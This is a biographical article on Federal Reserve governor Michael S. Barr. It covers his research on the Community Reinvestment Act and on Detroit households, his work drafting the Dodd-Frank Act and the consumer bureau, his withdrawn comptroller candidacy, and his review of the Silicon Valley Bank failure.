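# Michael S. Barr: from law professor and Treasury official to Federal Reserve governor

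## Education, the Clinton Treasury and research on poor households, to 2008

Michael S. Barr (born 1965) is an American legal scholar of financial regulation and a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He has spent most of his career at the University of Michigan and the US Treasury, where he helped write the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. He joined the Federal Reserve on July 19, 2022, and led its supervision of banks until February 28, 2025, when he left that post but remained a governor. *Michael S. Barr* (2023), the Federal Reserve's official biography, gives January 31, 2032 as the end of his term.

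The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms for terms of up to fourteen years. One of them also serves as Vice Chair for Supervision, a four-year post that the Dodd-Frank Act created. The Vice Chair leads the Federal Reserve's oversight and regulation of banks but has only one of the seven votes when the Board adopts a rule. All the governors and five presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks vote on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates.

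Barr earned a history degree from Yale College in 1987, with a senior thesis on the Black Consciousness Movement in South Africa. He then went to Magdalen College, Oxford, as a Rhodes scholar and completed an MPhil in international relations in 1989. At Yale Law School, where he graduated in 1992, he worked on a lawsuit that students and their teachers brought against the federal government on behalf of Haitian refugees, some of whom the government was holding at its naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Brandt Goldstein recounts the case in *Storming the Court*. In June 1993 a trial judge ordered the government to release the remaining detainees. That same month, the Supreme Court ruled on a separate question that the government could turn Haitians back at sea.

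Barr then clerked for Pierre Leval, at the time a trial judge in New York, and after that for Justice David Souter in the Supreme Court term that ran from October 1993 to the next summer. Law clerks spend about a year doing a judge's legal research and drafting memos and opinions. At the Supreme Court, they also review the petitions from which the justices choose their cases.

In 1994 Barr joined the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, an in-house strategy group for the Secretary of State, where he handled international economic matters. He then moved to the Treasury, where he was special assistant to Secretary Robert Rubin from 1995 and deputy assistant secretary for community development policy from 1997 to 2001. In testimony to the Senate committee considering his nomination to the Federal Reserve, he also recalled running a task force at the White House budget office on the economy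 of Washington, D.C. (Barr, *Statement of Michael S. Barr*, 2022).

### Moving money to poor areas

In the community development job, Barr was in charge of policies meant to get capital into places banks tend to avoid. The Community Development Financial Institutions Fund, which Congress created in 1994, gives grants, loans and equity to credit unions, loan funds and small banks whose main business is in poor areas. These specialist lenders generally have to match the federal money from other sources, and they lend out the combined sum. Barr helped design the Fund and set up the Treasury's Office of Community Development.

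Barr worked on the launch of the New Markets Tax Credit, enacted in December 2000. The Treasury awards approved intermediaries the right to offer the credits, and they raise money from investors and put it into businesses in low-income census tracts. Investors subtract 5 percent of their investment from their federal tax bill in each of the first three years and 6 percent in each of the next four, for a total of 39 percent.

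The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 applies to ordinary banks and involves no public spending. Congress passed it largely in response to redlining, the refusal to lend in minority neighborhoods, which lenders and the federal housing insurer had in some cases outlined in red on maps. The act sets no quota. Regulators examine how well each bank meets the credit needs of its whole community, including poorer areas, within the limits of sound banking, and publish a rating from "outstanding" down to "substantial noncompliance." Banks are under pressure to do well because regulators must weigh that record when a bank wants to merge or open a branch, and can refuse.

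For about a decade this had little effect. Examiners looked at matters such as how long a bank's board had spent discussing community needs, according to *Credit Where It Counts* (Barr, 2005). In 1989 Congress made the ratings public, and a regulator for the first time blocked a merger over a bank's record. New rules in 1995 based the examinations more on results. Lending now made up half of a large bank's grade, and investments and services a quarter each. (Barr helped rewrite those rules in 2023.) At the Treasury he defended the act within the administration and directed a two-part study of its effects, which researchers from the Brookings Institution and Harvard's Joint Center for Housing Studies carried out.

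### The case for the Community Reinvestment Act

Barr joined the University of Michigan's law faculty in 2001, on the advice of Ned Gramlich, a Michigan economist who was then a Federal Reserve governor. His best-known article from these years, *Credit Where It Counts*, answers legal scholarship that was mostly hostile to the Community Reinvestment Act. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller had argued in 1993 that the act pushed banks into risky, unprofitable loans and let activist groups hold up mergers until the banks paid them. Other critics called its standard too vague to count as law, or complained that it bound banks but not finance companies. Several thought direct subsidies would work better. Lawrence White argued on economic grounds that the act was redundant if loans in poor neighborhoods were profitable, since banks would make them anyway, and that it ordered banks to lose money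 if the loans were unprofitable.

Barr replied that some loans are profitable only if several banks lend at once. Where few houses sell, appraisers have few prices to go on, so a lender cannot be sure what its collateral is worth and does not lend. Fewer houses then sell, and values fall. A bank could pay to learn the neighborhood and find good borrowers, but its rivals could then use the resulting sale prices and credit histories for free. Each bank therefore waits for another to lend first. If all of them are obliged to lend, each can count on the others' loans to keep houses saleable. Barr gave racial discrimination as a separate reason to intervene. Because minority households were concentrated in poorer areas, a law about income could reach them too.

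If the critics were right, the act should either have changed nothing or produced a lot of bad loans. The Treasury study found that between 1993 and 1998 banks and their affiliates increased the number of mortgages of the kind the act rewards by 39 percent, compared with 17 percent for their other mortgages. But the economy was booming, interest rates were low, and regulators were enforcing fair-lending laws more strictly. A follow-up compared banks with lenders the act didn't cover. The banks' home-purchase lending to poorer borrowers and areas would have been 20 percent lower over 1993–1999 if it had grown only as fast as those lenders' did. The Joint Center later estimated that the act raised the share of mortgages going to such borrowers and areas by the same amount as a 1.3-percentage-point fall in unemployment would have, which is about half the fall that actually occurred.

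Critics pointed out that finance companies not covered by the act had expanded even faster in poor neighborhoods. Barr answered that 85 percent of that growth came from specialists in manufactured-home loans and subprime loans, which carry higher rates for borrowers with weaker credit records. Most of the subprime growth was in refinancing, which did not help people buy homes. In the cheaper prime market, covered banks and their affiliates increased their share of all lending to poorer borrowers and areas from 66 to 71 percent.

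Some of the evidence is thin. The theory predicts that homes should change hands more often in poorer tracts where banks have obligations than in poorer tracts where they have none, but the Joint Center found turnover rates of 6.24 percent in the first group and 6.21 percent in the second. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board looked for effects on neighborhoods and got inconclusive results. Two further studies found that banks with poor or falling ratings did not respond by lending more to the groups in question. Barr replied to the Board's economists that banks change their practices across a whole business, so comparing neighboring tracts will miss most of the effect. That is plausible, but it also makes the effect harder to detect by any method. He conceded that no study of so complicated a market could settle the matter, and part of his evidence came from research he had directed himself.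 The figures make a fair case that the act shifted lending, but they are much less informative about whether poor neighborhoods ended up better off.

Even scholars who accepted the act's aims wanted clearer rules. Michael Klausner proposed letting banks trade their obligations, as polluters trade permits, and Peter Swire proposed exempting a bank from scrutiny during a merger if it had already reached a set level of lending. Barr preferred the loose standard. He argued that banks differ too much for one number to suit them all, and that an open-ended standard gives residents a reason to take part in debates over its meaning. Macey and Miller had criticized much the same participation as the work of pressure groups.

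Barr argued only that the act, given that it exists, is worth keeping. In 2004 and early 2005, regulators had proposed lightening examinations for smaller institutions. Barr (2005), in *Credit Where It Counts*, a policy brief with the same main title as the article, urged them to withdraw or substantially change the proposals. *The Community Reinvestment Act*, a later paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, again argues for repeal or, failing that, tradeable obligations. It adds that some banks may meet their duty by lending to the richer residents of poor areas.

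### The Detroit survey

In *Banking the Poor*, Barr (2004) wrote about households that lack bank accounts and pay heavily for simple transactions such as cashing a paycheck. Michigan's Survey Research Center then picked him to lead the Detroit Area Study, a survey the university had run for more than fifty years. He raised nearly $800,000 for it, according to the law school magazine's introduction to one of his talks.

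*And Banking for All?* (Barr, Dokko and Keys 2009) describes the survey's design. Between July 2005 and March 2006, interviewers questioned 1,003 people in person for an average of 76 minutes, and 65 percent of those approached took part. The researchers drew households at random from census tracts in three counties, taking more from the poorer tracts, and then picked one adult at random from each household. Most of the analysis covers the 938 respondents in tracts where the median income was no more than 80 percent of the metropolitan area's. These respondents had a median household income of $20,000, and about a third were below the poverty line. The results represent neighborhoods like these in Detroit, not the country as a whole.

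Twenty-seven percent had neither a checking nor a savings account. Seventy percent of that group had once had an account, which either they or the bank had closed. People with accounts also used services thought to be for people without them. Sixty-five percent had recently bought money orders, compared with 77 percent of those without accounts.

The Detroit households reported spending far less on financial services than earlier research, including Barr's, had estimated. Their median yearly spending was $98 on transactions and $41 on credit, and for most households the total was about 1 percent of income. The earlier research had used the posted fees of check-cashing shops to calculate that a household without an account would pay $400 to $600 a year to cash $20,000 of income. The Detroit households avoided the most expensive options by spending more time, for instance by going in person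 to a bill-payment center, as 37 percent did. Barr and colleagues concluded that signing people up for accounts would do little good unless banks also changed the accounts, whose minimum balances and overdraft fees suit people with money to spare.

The project produced two books: *Insufficient Funds* (2009), which Barr edited with the economist Rebecca Blank, and *No Slack* (2012). "Slack" is the ease with which a household can adjust when income drops or a bill arrives. Savings, insurance or cheap credit provide some slack, and without them a minor car accident may lead to a lost job. In the introduction to *No Slack*, Barr (2012) reports that 42 percent of respondents never saved.

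The same chapter reports that Black homeowners paid mortgage rates 1.1 percentage points higher on average than homeowners of other races in similar neighborhoods, after the researchers adjusted for income, creditworthiness and other factors. They were also more than twice as likely to have a prepayment penalty or a balloon payment, a large sum due at the end of the loan. Lenders may have seen financial details that the survey missed, so these differences do not prove discrimination, but they are hard to reconcile with a mortgage market that was working well. Barr and Schaffa (2016) found in *Nothing left to lose?* that low- and moderate-income Detroit households also lost jobs and assets because of the recession after 2008.

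### The opt-out mortgage

The interviews took place at the height of the subprime boom. By the autumn of 2008 many of its loans had failed, and Barr was working with Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at Harvard, and Eldar Shafir, a psychologist at Princeton, on why people had taken out mortgages they could not afford. *An Opt-Out Home Mortgage System* (Shafir, Barr and Mullainathan, 2008) set out a remedy in September, and *Behaviorally Informed Financial Services Regulation* (Barr, Mullainathan and Shafir, 2008) gave a fuller account in October.

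They start from the premise that firms compete for customers who make mistakes. Many people underestimate compound interest, so they save too little and borrow too much. A bank would like to correct the undersaving, which reduces its deposits, but the overborrowing brings it business. The standard example of a successful behavioral policy is automatic enrollment in a retirement plan. Most workers stay in even though they can opt out, and employers have no reason to talk them out of it. A mortgage lender, however, often has a reason to talk borrowers out of a default option.

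Under the plan, lenders would have to offer any borrower who met reasonable underwriting criteria a standard mortgage, such as a thirty-year fixed-rate loan repaid in full through regular payments. Regulators would define one or a few standard loans, and lenders could charge any interest rate. Borrowers would get a standard loan unless they chose a different one after the lender or broker had honestly and clearly explained that loan's terms and risks.

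Making a standard loan the default would probably fail if borrowers could simply waive it. Borrowers tend to look at the first monthly payment, so a loan with a low introductory rate appeals to them even if it costs more later. Brokers could also earn a "yield spread premium," a payment for getting a borrower to accept a higher rate than the borrower qualified for. A broker with that incentive would steer customers away from the standard loan, and they would sign the waiver as routine paperwork.

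So Barr and colleagues wanted to make the default "sticky" by making it costly for the lender when a customer opted out and came to harm. In one version, a borrower who had opted out and later fell behind could argue in foreclosure or bankruptcy that the disclosure had been inadequate. If the court found that it would not have conveyed the key terms and risks to a typical borrower, the court could change or cancel the loan. In another version, a regulator would check disclosures and fine lenders for inadequate ones. Under either version, lenders could still sell unusual mortgages but would have a reason to sell them only to people who understood them.

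Barr and his co-authors acknowledged that legal uncertainty might make lenders warier of first-time and low-income buyers. They suggested adding five- and seven-year adjustable mortgages to the standard set, because some of these buyers do better with a less standard loan. They also accepted that in some credit markets the worst firms might already be so dominant that even a sticky default would fail. Later evidence lends that worry some support. In *When Nudges Fail*, the legal scholar Lauren Willis points to defaults outside retirement saving that did not hold, and warns that the people who opt out may be the ones who most needed to stay in. By then, the Treasury had already proposed a version of the idea, in its 2009 plan for standard consumer products.

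## Writing the Dodd-Frank Act and returning to Michigan, 2009–2022

Barr took leave from Michigan in 2009 to work for Timothy Geithner, President Obama's first Treasury secretary. In his *Opening Statement* (2009) to the Senate Banking Committee, he said that research on how people actually behave should inform policy. He took office in May as assistant secretary for financial institutions. The assistant secretary develops the Treasury's policy on banks, credit unions and consumer finance and argues for it in Congress, but does not supervise any bank. Until March 27, 2010, Barr was also acting under secretary for domestic finance, the official the assistant secretary normally reports to.

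Accounts differ on when Barr left the Treasury. His Federal Reserve biography and the author's note in Barr (2015), a law review article, give his dates of service as 2009–2010, but some reference works say he left in January 2011. He was still in office on September 23, 2010, the date of *Speech by Assistant Secretary Michael S. Barr at the Aspen Institute* (2010), and probably left around the end of that year.

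### From white paper to law

The administration presented its plan for financial reform on June 17, 2009, in a Treasury white paper. It proposed stricter oversight of the largest financial firms, whether or not they were banks, and a procedure for winding them up outside the bankruptcy courts if they failed. It also proposed a single agency to protect consumers of financial products. Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor, had suggested such an agency several years earlier, as Brookings' *The CFPB where to go from here* recounts. On June 30 the Treasury sent Congress a draft bill to create the agency, announcing the bill in *Administration's Regulatory Reform Agenda Moves Forward* (2009).

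The Treasury had unusual influence over the text. Robert Kaiser, a Washington Post reporter who followed the bill for his book *Act of Congress*, recounts that Obama told Barney Frank, the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, that the administration would largely write it, and Frank agreed. The book also includes a Treasury official's description of intense brainstorming sessions that mostly produced ideas other people had already suggested, according to Roll Call's review, *'Act of Congress' Details Sausage-Making That Was Dodd-Frank Law* (2013). The reviewer noted that most of the people Kaiser cited were Democrats.

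According to a timeline from Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigned for the law, the House passed its bill on December 11, 2009, and the Senate passed a different one on May 20, 2010. Negotiators from the two chambers issued a combined text on June 29, and Obama signed it on July 21. American Banker's *Where the Fed's Michael Barr goes from here* calls overseeing the drafting Barr's "crowning achievement" and credits him with a key role in winning bipartisan support. However, only three Republicans in each chamber voted for the final bill.

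### The consumer agency

Barr made his fullest case for the new agency in *Creating a Consumer Financial Protection Agency* (2009), which he presented to the Senate Banking Committee that July. Several federal bodies then shared the job of protecting borrowers, and most had other priorities. The bank regulators' main task was to keep banks solvent, so they tended to treat a misleading loan as a legal or reputational risk to the bank. Examiners checked that the interest rate appeared in large enough type, but not whether the borrower could understand the loan.

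Independent mortgage companies and brokers had no federal examiners. They took business from banks by selling riskier loans, and banks lowered their own standards to compete. A bank could also switch to a more lenient regulator, which gave regulators a reason not to be strict. By Barr's account, regulators did not agree on general standards for subprime mortgages until June 2007. The subprime boom was nearly over by then, and two years had passed since a survey of loan officers showed lending standards slipping.

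Credit card regulation had a similar problem. The Federal Reserve wrote the rules while another agency supervised most of the big issuers, and each waited for the other to act. Congress responded by passing the Credit CARD Act, which Obama signed on May 22, 2009. It banned most retroactive increases in interest rates on existing balances and required notice of other increases. Barr helped develop the act, although the Senate was still considering his nomination that month.

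Bankers objected that an agency with no responsibility for a bank's solvency might impose rules that weakened it. They also expected another layer of regulation, fewer products and a patchwork of state laws, since states would be free to go further than the federal rules. Barr replied that the loans that had hurt consumers had hurt banks too. A bank regulator would have one of the five seats on the agency's board, and the agency would have to consult the other bank regulators before it adopted a rule. On state law, he said that major consumer statutes already set only a minimum, and that states had legislated because the federal government had not. He predicted that they would feel less need to if there were a strong federal agency, but offered little evidence for this beyond the history of mortgage lending.

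Small lenders complained that they would pay for other firms' misconduct. Barr told a House subcommittee that they stood to gain, because honest credit unions were losing customers to firms that advertised a good deal and then switched the terms (CU Times, *Treasury Official Says New Consumer Agency Would Help CUs*, 2009). By his own figures, banks, thrifts (savings banks) and their affiliates made about half of all subprime loans in 2005 and 2006, so sending examiners to unsupervised independent lenders would not have been enough. His case also depended heavily on his claim that a regulator with a single mission would ask better questions.

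Congress created the agency as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) but made some large changes. It has one director instead of a board, and its money comes from the Federal Reserve instead of from Congress and fees on firms. A council of regulators can overturn its rules by a two-thirds vote, which partly addresses the bankers' worry about solvency. The white paper would have moved the Community Reinvestment Act to the new agency, but Congress left it with the bank regulators.

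Barr also had to accept limits on the bureau's reach. Camden Fine, then the chief lobbyist for community banks, recalled that Barr "stuck to his guns" against exempting banks with less than $10 billion in assets, according to Rocha (2021), writing for S&P Global. Under the compromise, the bureau's rules apply to those banks, but their existing regulators examine them. Car dealers who arrange loans without lending their own money won an exemption over the administration's opposition, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional negotiators wrap up work on financial reform legislation*.

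According to Kaiser, the bureau was also the biggest obstacle to Republican votes in the Senate. Warren, in her 2014 book *A Fighting Chance*, credited Barr with helping to make the bureau strong. Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, called it "unconstitutional and unaccountable" in 2022. Both views appear in Cook (2022), *Biden to nominate Michael Barr as the Federal Reserve's chief banking supervisor*. The Supreme Court had accepted part of the constitutional complaint in 2020, when it ruled that the president must be able to dismiss the bureau's single director at will, but it let the bureau stand.

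### The "plain vanilla" proposal

The white paper also included an idea from Barr's 2008 work with Mullainathan and Shafir, that lenders should have to offer a standard mortgage. Under the Treasury's version, the agency could define simple "plain vanilla" products and require firms to offer them alongside their other products. Barr's example was a lender selling mortgages whose payments could suddenly jump. The agency might require it to offer a thirty-year fixed-rate loan as well, or an adjustable loan with straightforward terms.

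The Treasury's bill was milder than the "sticky" default of the 2008 plan because it gave the agency a power it might never use. The agency had to consider whether a requirement would make credit harder to get, and Barr told the Senate that the approach "may not work in all contexts." He presented it as a way to avoid outright bans on risky terms.

Banks and their allies said the government would be designing financial products. A firm that specialized in one kind of loan might have to sell another, and lenders feared lawsuits from customers who had turned down the standard product and later regretted it. Frank removed the requirement to offer standard products from the House bill in September 2009, and Geithner accepted the change the next day. The administration chose to protect the agency itself, which already made the bank lobby and many moderate Democrats uneasy.

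A related idea did become law in the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires mortgage lenders to check that borrowers can repay. The act legally protects lenders who make "qualified mortgages," which cannot have features such as a growing loan balance. If a lender makes another kind of loan without a proper check, the borrower can raise that as a defense in foreclosure. Lenders therefore take on extra legal risk when they depart from the standard product, much as Barr and his co-authors had wanted. But lenders must check whether borrowers can afford the loan, not whether they understand it, and lenders do not have to offer a qualified mortgage. The act also banned brokers' yield spread premiums.

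### Trading, state law and industrial loan companies

Barr also argued for three provisions that had mixed success in Congress. One was the Volcker rule, named after the former Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker, which stops banks with insured deposits from trading for their own profit. Obama proposed it in January 2010, after the House had passed its bill. The ban is hard to apply because banks also buy and sell securities so that their customers can trade when they wish, a service called market-making. A bank holding a large stock of bonds may be serving customers, betting on the price, or both. Congress adopted the ban with exceptions for market-making and hedging, and let banks put up to 3 percent of their core capital into hedge funds and private equity funds. Regulators did not agree on detailed rules until December 2013.

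The second provision concerned state consumer law. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, had declared that many state lending laws did not apply to those banks. This mattered because several states had been trying to restrict abusive mortgages. The white paper proposed making national banks follow state consumer laws as other businesses do. Congress adopted only part of this proposal. The comptroller can still override a state law, but must show case by case that the law significantly interferes with a bank's business. The banks' subsidiaries lost their exemption.

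Barr had the least success with industrial loan companies. These are banks, mostly chartered in Utah, that can take insured deposits even though a commercial company owns them. Ordinarily, a company that owns a bank must accept Federal Reserve supervision and stay out of most other business. The Treasury wanted to apply those rules to owners of industrial loan companies. Congress instead froze deposit insurance for new ones with commercial owners for three years and ordered a study. The exemption survived, and regulators began approving new applications again in 2020.

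### Derivatives, bank size and foreclosures

In June 2010 Bloomberg Businessweek called Barr Wall Street's "nemesis" at the Treasury, but many progressives thought the Treasury was protecting Wall Street. One dispute was over derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas proposed that banks with federal backing move their derivatives dealing into separate affiliates, so that insured deposits would not support it. Barr publicly opposed going that far.

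Bank regulators objected that banks use the same contracts to reduce their own risks. For instance, a bank with many fixed-rate loans can use a swap to protect itself if interest rates rise. Under Lincoln's original wording, such a bank might have lost its deposit insurance for hedging. This was a real problem, but an exception for hedging could have solved it without dropping the rest of the proposal. Congress adopted a similar exception and also let banks keep most of their ordinary interest-rate and currency business. In December 2014, Congress repealed most of the remaining restrictions.

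Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman proposed an amendment that would have forced the largest banks to shrink by capping each bank's share of the country's insured deposits at 10 percent and its other borrowing at 2 percent of national income. The Treasury opposed the amendment, and the Senate rejected it 61 to 33 in May 2010. An unnamed Treasury official told New York magazine that it would probably have passed with the administration's support, which seems doubtful given the margin.

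The administration answered that size was only one source of danger, since many smaller firms can fail together if they hold the same bad assets. It preferred to make big banks hold more capital (owners' money that absorbs losses) and to make their failure manageable. The act lets regulators take over a failing financial giant, impose the losses on shareholders and creditors, and recover any shortfall from other large firms. Toomey called this a bailout mechanism because the government can lend money during the process. The law forbids leaving taxpayers with the loss, but regulators had never used the procedure by 2022, so neither side could cite a case as evidence. In 2013, Roll Call still considered it an open question whether the act had ended "too big to fail."

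Progressives also blamed Barr for the Home Affordable Modification Program, which he helped design. It paid mortgage companies to lower the monthly payments of homeowners at risk of foreclosure. The administration had hoped to help three to four million households, but the program reached far fewer. Barr and two officials from the Bush Treasury later defended it in a book on the crisis, writing that it and other programs had kept millions of people in their homes. Rocha reports that they also conceded that both administrations should have "acted more forcefully from the start," a point on which the critics were largely right.

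### Michigan again

Back in Ann Arbor, Barr founded the university's Center on Finance, Law and Policy, which brings together researchers from different departments to study financial regulation and products. Other projects continued his earlier work in Detroit. In 2015 he helped create the Entrepreneurs of Color Fund, which lends to minority business owners in the city. The next year he co-founded the Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project, in which students of law, business, design and engineering help small firms with tasks such as contracts, accounts and branding.

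He also wrote a textbook, *Financial Regulation: Law and Policy*, with Howell Jackson of Harvard and Margaret Tahyar, a lawyer who advises banks. It came out in 2016, with new editions in 2018 and 2021. In the 2015 article, he examined how regulators can be independent and still answer to the public. He argued that a system could balance the two and still fail if it did not protect households from abuse and the economy from financial collapse.

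Barr became dean of Michigan's Gerald R. Ford School of Public Policy on August 1, 2017, for a five-year term. In 2019 the school opened the Weiser Diplomacy Center, which prepares students for careers in foreign affairs, and in 2021 it opened a Center for Racial Justice. The sociologist Celeste Watkins-Hayes, the racial justice center's founding director, became interim dean when Barr left for the Federal Reserve.

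Barr continued to defend the CFPB as dean. When its director, Richard Cordray, resigned in November 2017, he made Leandra English his deputy so that she would take over. President Trump instead appointed his budget director, Mick Mulvaney. Barr said on a press call that the Dodd-Frank Act plainly put the deputy in charge, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's website. In a lawsuit brought by English, a federal judge declined to remove Mulvaney, reasoning that a more general law on vacancies also applied. English dropped the suit the following year.

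### The comptroller candidacy

The Obama administration considered Barr for director of the CFPB in 2010 and for the Federal Reserve Board in 2014, when liberals brought up his record on derivatives. In January 2021, newspapers reported that President Biden was likely to choose him as comptroller of the currency, the head of the office that supervises national banks.

Opposition began almost immediately. On January 21 the Revolving Door Project, which investigates appointees' ties to business, joined two other progressive groups in a statement against him, *Department of the Obvious* (2021). They wanted Mehrsa Baradaran instead, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, who had written a history of Black banks and favored letting post offices provide bank accounts. Sherrod Brown, soon to chair the Senate Banking Committee, was also lobbying for her, according to Mashayekhi's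 *Biden's pick for top bank regulator reignites tensions between progressives, moderates* (2021). One activist wrote to Biden's transition team threatening a hunger strike.

The main complaint was about Barr's paid and unpaid ties to financial technology, or "fintech," firms.

He sat on the advisory boards of LendingClub, an online lender, from 2013 to 2020 and Ripple Labs, a cryptocurrency payments company, from 2015 to 2017. He also advised the Alliance for Innovative Regulation, which has fintech funding and wants to modernize financial rules. The comptroller's office was then deciding which fintech and cryptocurrency firms could have national bank charters, so as comptroller he might have had to rule on the industry he had been advising.

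That was a reasonable concern about a conflict of interest, but some of the supporting claims were weaker. Regulators sued Ripple in December 2020 over its sales of digital currency. Barr had left three years earlier, although some of the disputed sales took place while he was there. Common Dreams' *After Progressive Pick Forced Out, Biden Taps Crypto-Linked Michael Barr* (2022) repeats a charge by the journalist David Dayen that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland called LendingClub "predatory" in 2017. The bank's paper was about loans like LendingClub's in general, and the bank withdrew it after critics questioned the data. The Revolving Door Project also suggested that Barr might let banks use facial recognition to identify customers, but it inferred this from the views of groups around him.

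In a 2019 paper, Barr called some fintech innovations "frankly over-hyped" and warned of a "race to the bottom" in sales practices between banks and other lenders. He and LendingClub had both worked on a Small Business Borrowers' Bill of Rights, which called for clear loan terms and no hidden fees. Business borrowers have much less legal protection than consumers, so the project addressed a real gap, though it also suited a lender that wanted to look more responsible than its rivals.

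His defenders included people who had spent years on opposite sides of banking disputes. In Politico, White (2021) quoted Fine, the former lobbyist for community banks, as saying progressives "could not ask for a better person," and Buzz Roberts, who led an association of affordable-housing lenders, as calling the attacks unfair. The head of the Opportunity Finance Network, which represents lenders in poor communities, also backed Barr. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition praised both him and Baradaran.

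Within weeks, Biden was no longer expected to nominate Barr after "a torrent of opposition from liberal Democrats," according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Ex-Treasury Official Barr All But Ruled Out for OCC Post* (2021). Baradaran did not get the job either. Biden eventually nominated Saule Omarova, a Cornell law professor, who withdrew in December 2021 after Republicans and several moderate Democrats opposed her. In *Statement of President Joe Biden and Nominee for Office of the Comptroller* (2021), Biden said she had faced "inappropriate personal attacks." When Biden picked Barr for the Federal Reserve the following April, Brown and Warren told the White House they were comfortable with the choice, Cook reported.

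## Vice Chair for Supervision, July 2022 to February 2025

Randal Quarles, a Trump appointee, stepped down as Vice Chair for Supervision in October 2021. President Biden first chose Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former Federal Reserve governor, to replace him. She withdrew on March 15, 2022, after Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia, joined Republicans in opposing her over her views on climate risk, which left her short of votes in an evenly divided Senate. On April 15, Biden said he would nominate Barr, noting in a White House statement that Barr had helped create the position.

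Cook reported that Barr had signaled he would accept the ethics limits Warren wanted for all Federal Reserve nominees. He would stay out of matters involving former employers and clients for four years, and he would not work for a financial company for four years after leaving office. This addressed part of the complaint about his fintech ties, which had ended his chances of becoming comptroller.

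At his hearing on May 19, Barr told senators that inflation was "running far too high" and promised to help bring it down. He also promised a resilient and fair financial system, with "clear rules of the road" for innovation. His opening statement did not mention bank capital, which became the main dispute of his tenure. The Senate confirmed him on July 13 by 66 votes to 28, with at least sixteen Republicans supporting him. In September he said he was conducting a "holistic review" of capital requirements and suggested that he might support raising them. Banks and Republican senators objected, according to Fortune (2023).

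### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, in Santa Clara, California, served venture capital firms and the startups they invest in. These customers had a lot of cash during the pandemic, and the bank's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021. Federal insurance covers only the first $250,000 per depositor, which left about 94 percent of the bank's deposits uninsured.

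The bank put much of the money into long-term, fixed-rate bonds. Such bonds lose value when interest rates rise, because buyers can earn more on new ones. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 percent of its face value if new ten-year bonds pay 4 percent. The owner still gets the full face value back after ten years, but takes a loss if forced to sell early. The FOMC began raising rates from near zero in March 2022 and had taken them above 4.5 percent by the following February.

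A bank can survive losses like these if its depositors stay. Accounting rules let it value bonds it intends to hold to maturity at roughly what it paid for them. Such bonds made up almost six times as large a share of Silicon Valley Bank's assets as at similar banks. The bank's managers expected rates to fall again in 2023, so they removed its hedges against rising rates, which increased its short-term profit. They also left the chief risk officer job unfilled from April 2022 until January 2023.

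Meanwhile, the bank's customers were using up their cash. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Uninsured depositors then had good reason to withdraw their money, since anyone who waited might end up with a claim on a failed bank. They took out more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals on March 10, the day California's bank regulator closed the bank.

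Two days later, federal officials promised to protect all its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. Officials estimated in May that the failure had cost the deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion. It was the second-largest bank failure in US history until First Republic Bank collapsed that month.

### The review

On March 13 Barr took charge of a review of how the Federal Reserve had supervised the bank. He assigned the review to staff who had not directly supervised the bank, and they had less than seven weeks to complete it. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the report warns that longer study could lead to different conclusions. Barr published the report on April 28, along with more than two dozen confidential supervisory documents.

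The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* lists the bank's managers and directors first among the causes. The bank had failed its own tests of whether it could withstand heavy withdrawals. When its risk measures looked bad, managers changed the assumptions behind them instead of dealing with the risks.

The reviewers also criticized the Federal Reserve's examiners, who had rated the bank's liquidity "strong" and its management "satisfactory" from 2017 through 2021. Examiners noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they did. By then it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve (2023).

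Only the reviewers' last finding, about deregulation, was controversial. A 2018 law had raised the asset threshold at which stricter rules automatically apply to a bank from $50 billion to $250 billion, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve loosened its rules for many large banks. As a result, Silicon Valley Bank had lower capital and liquidity requirements. The reviewers added that pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more proof before acting had slowed supervisors down. But they conceded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure." Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell endorsed Barr's recommendations.

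### Objections to the review

Michelle Bowman, a governor whom Trump had appointed, complained in June 2023 that the report was "the product of one board member" and that the other governors had not reviewed it before publication (Central Banking, *Fed's Bowman questions Barr's bank failures report*). Barr was also judging a period that included his own first eight months in charge of supervision. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution criticized the report for not mentioning that the bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, had sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised his bank (American Banker, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*).

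American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* faults the reviewers for blaming the 2018 law instead of inflation and the Federal Reserve's rate increases. Rising rates did set off the losses, but other banks faced the same rates, and most had fewer uninsured deposits and survived.

The Federal Reserve's inspector general provided the most useful check on Barr's report in a separate review published in September 2023. The inspector general agreed that the bank's managers were mainly to blame but criticized the examiners more sharply. The examiners had spent fewer hours on the bank in 2020 than in 2018, although it was growing fast, and the team responsible was used to smaller banks. The inspector general found that the 2018 law had weakened supervision only while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame Quarles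 for a less assertive culture.

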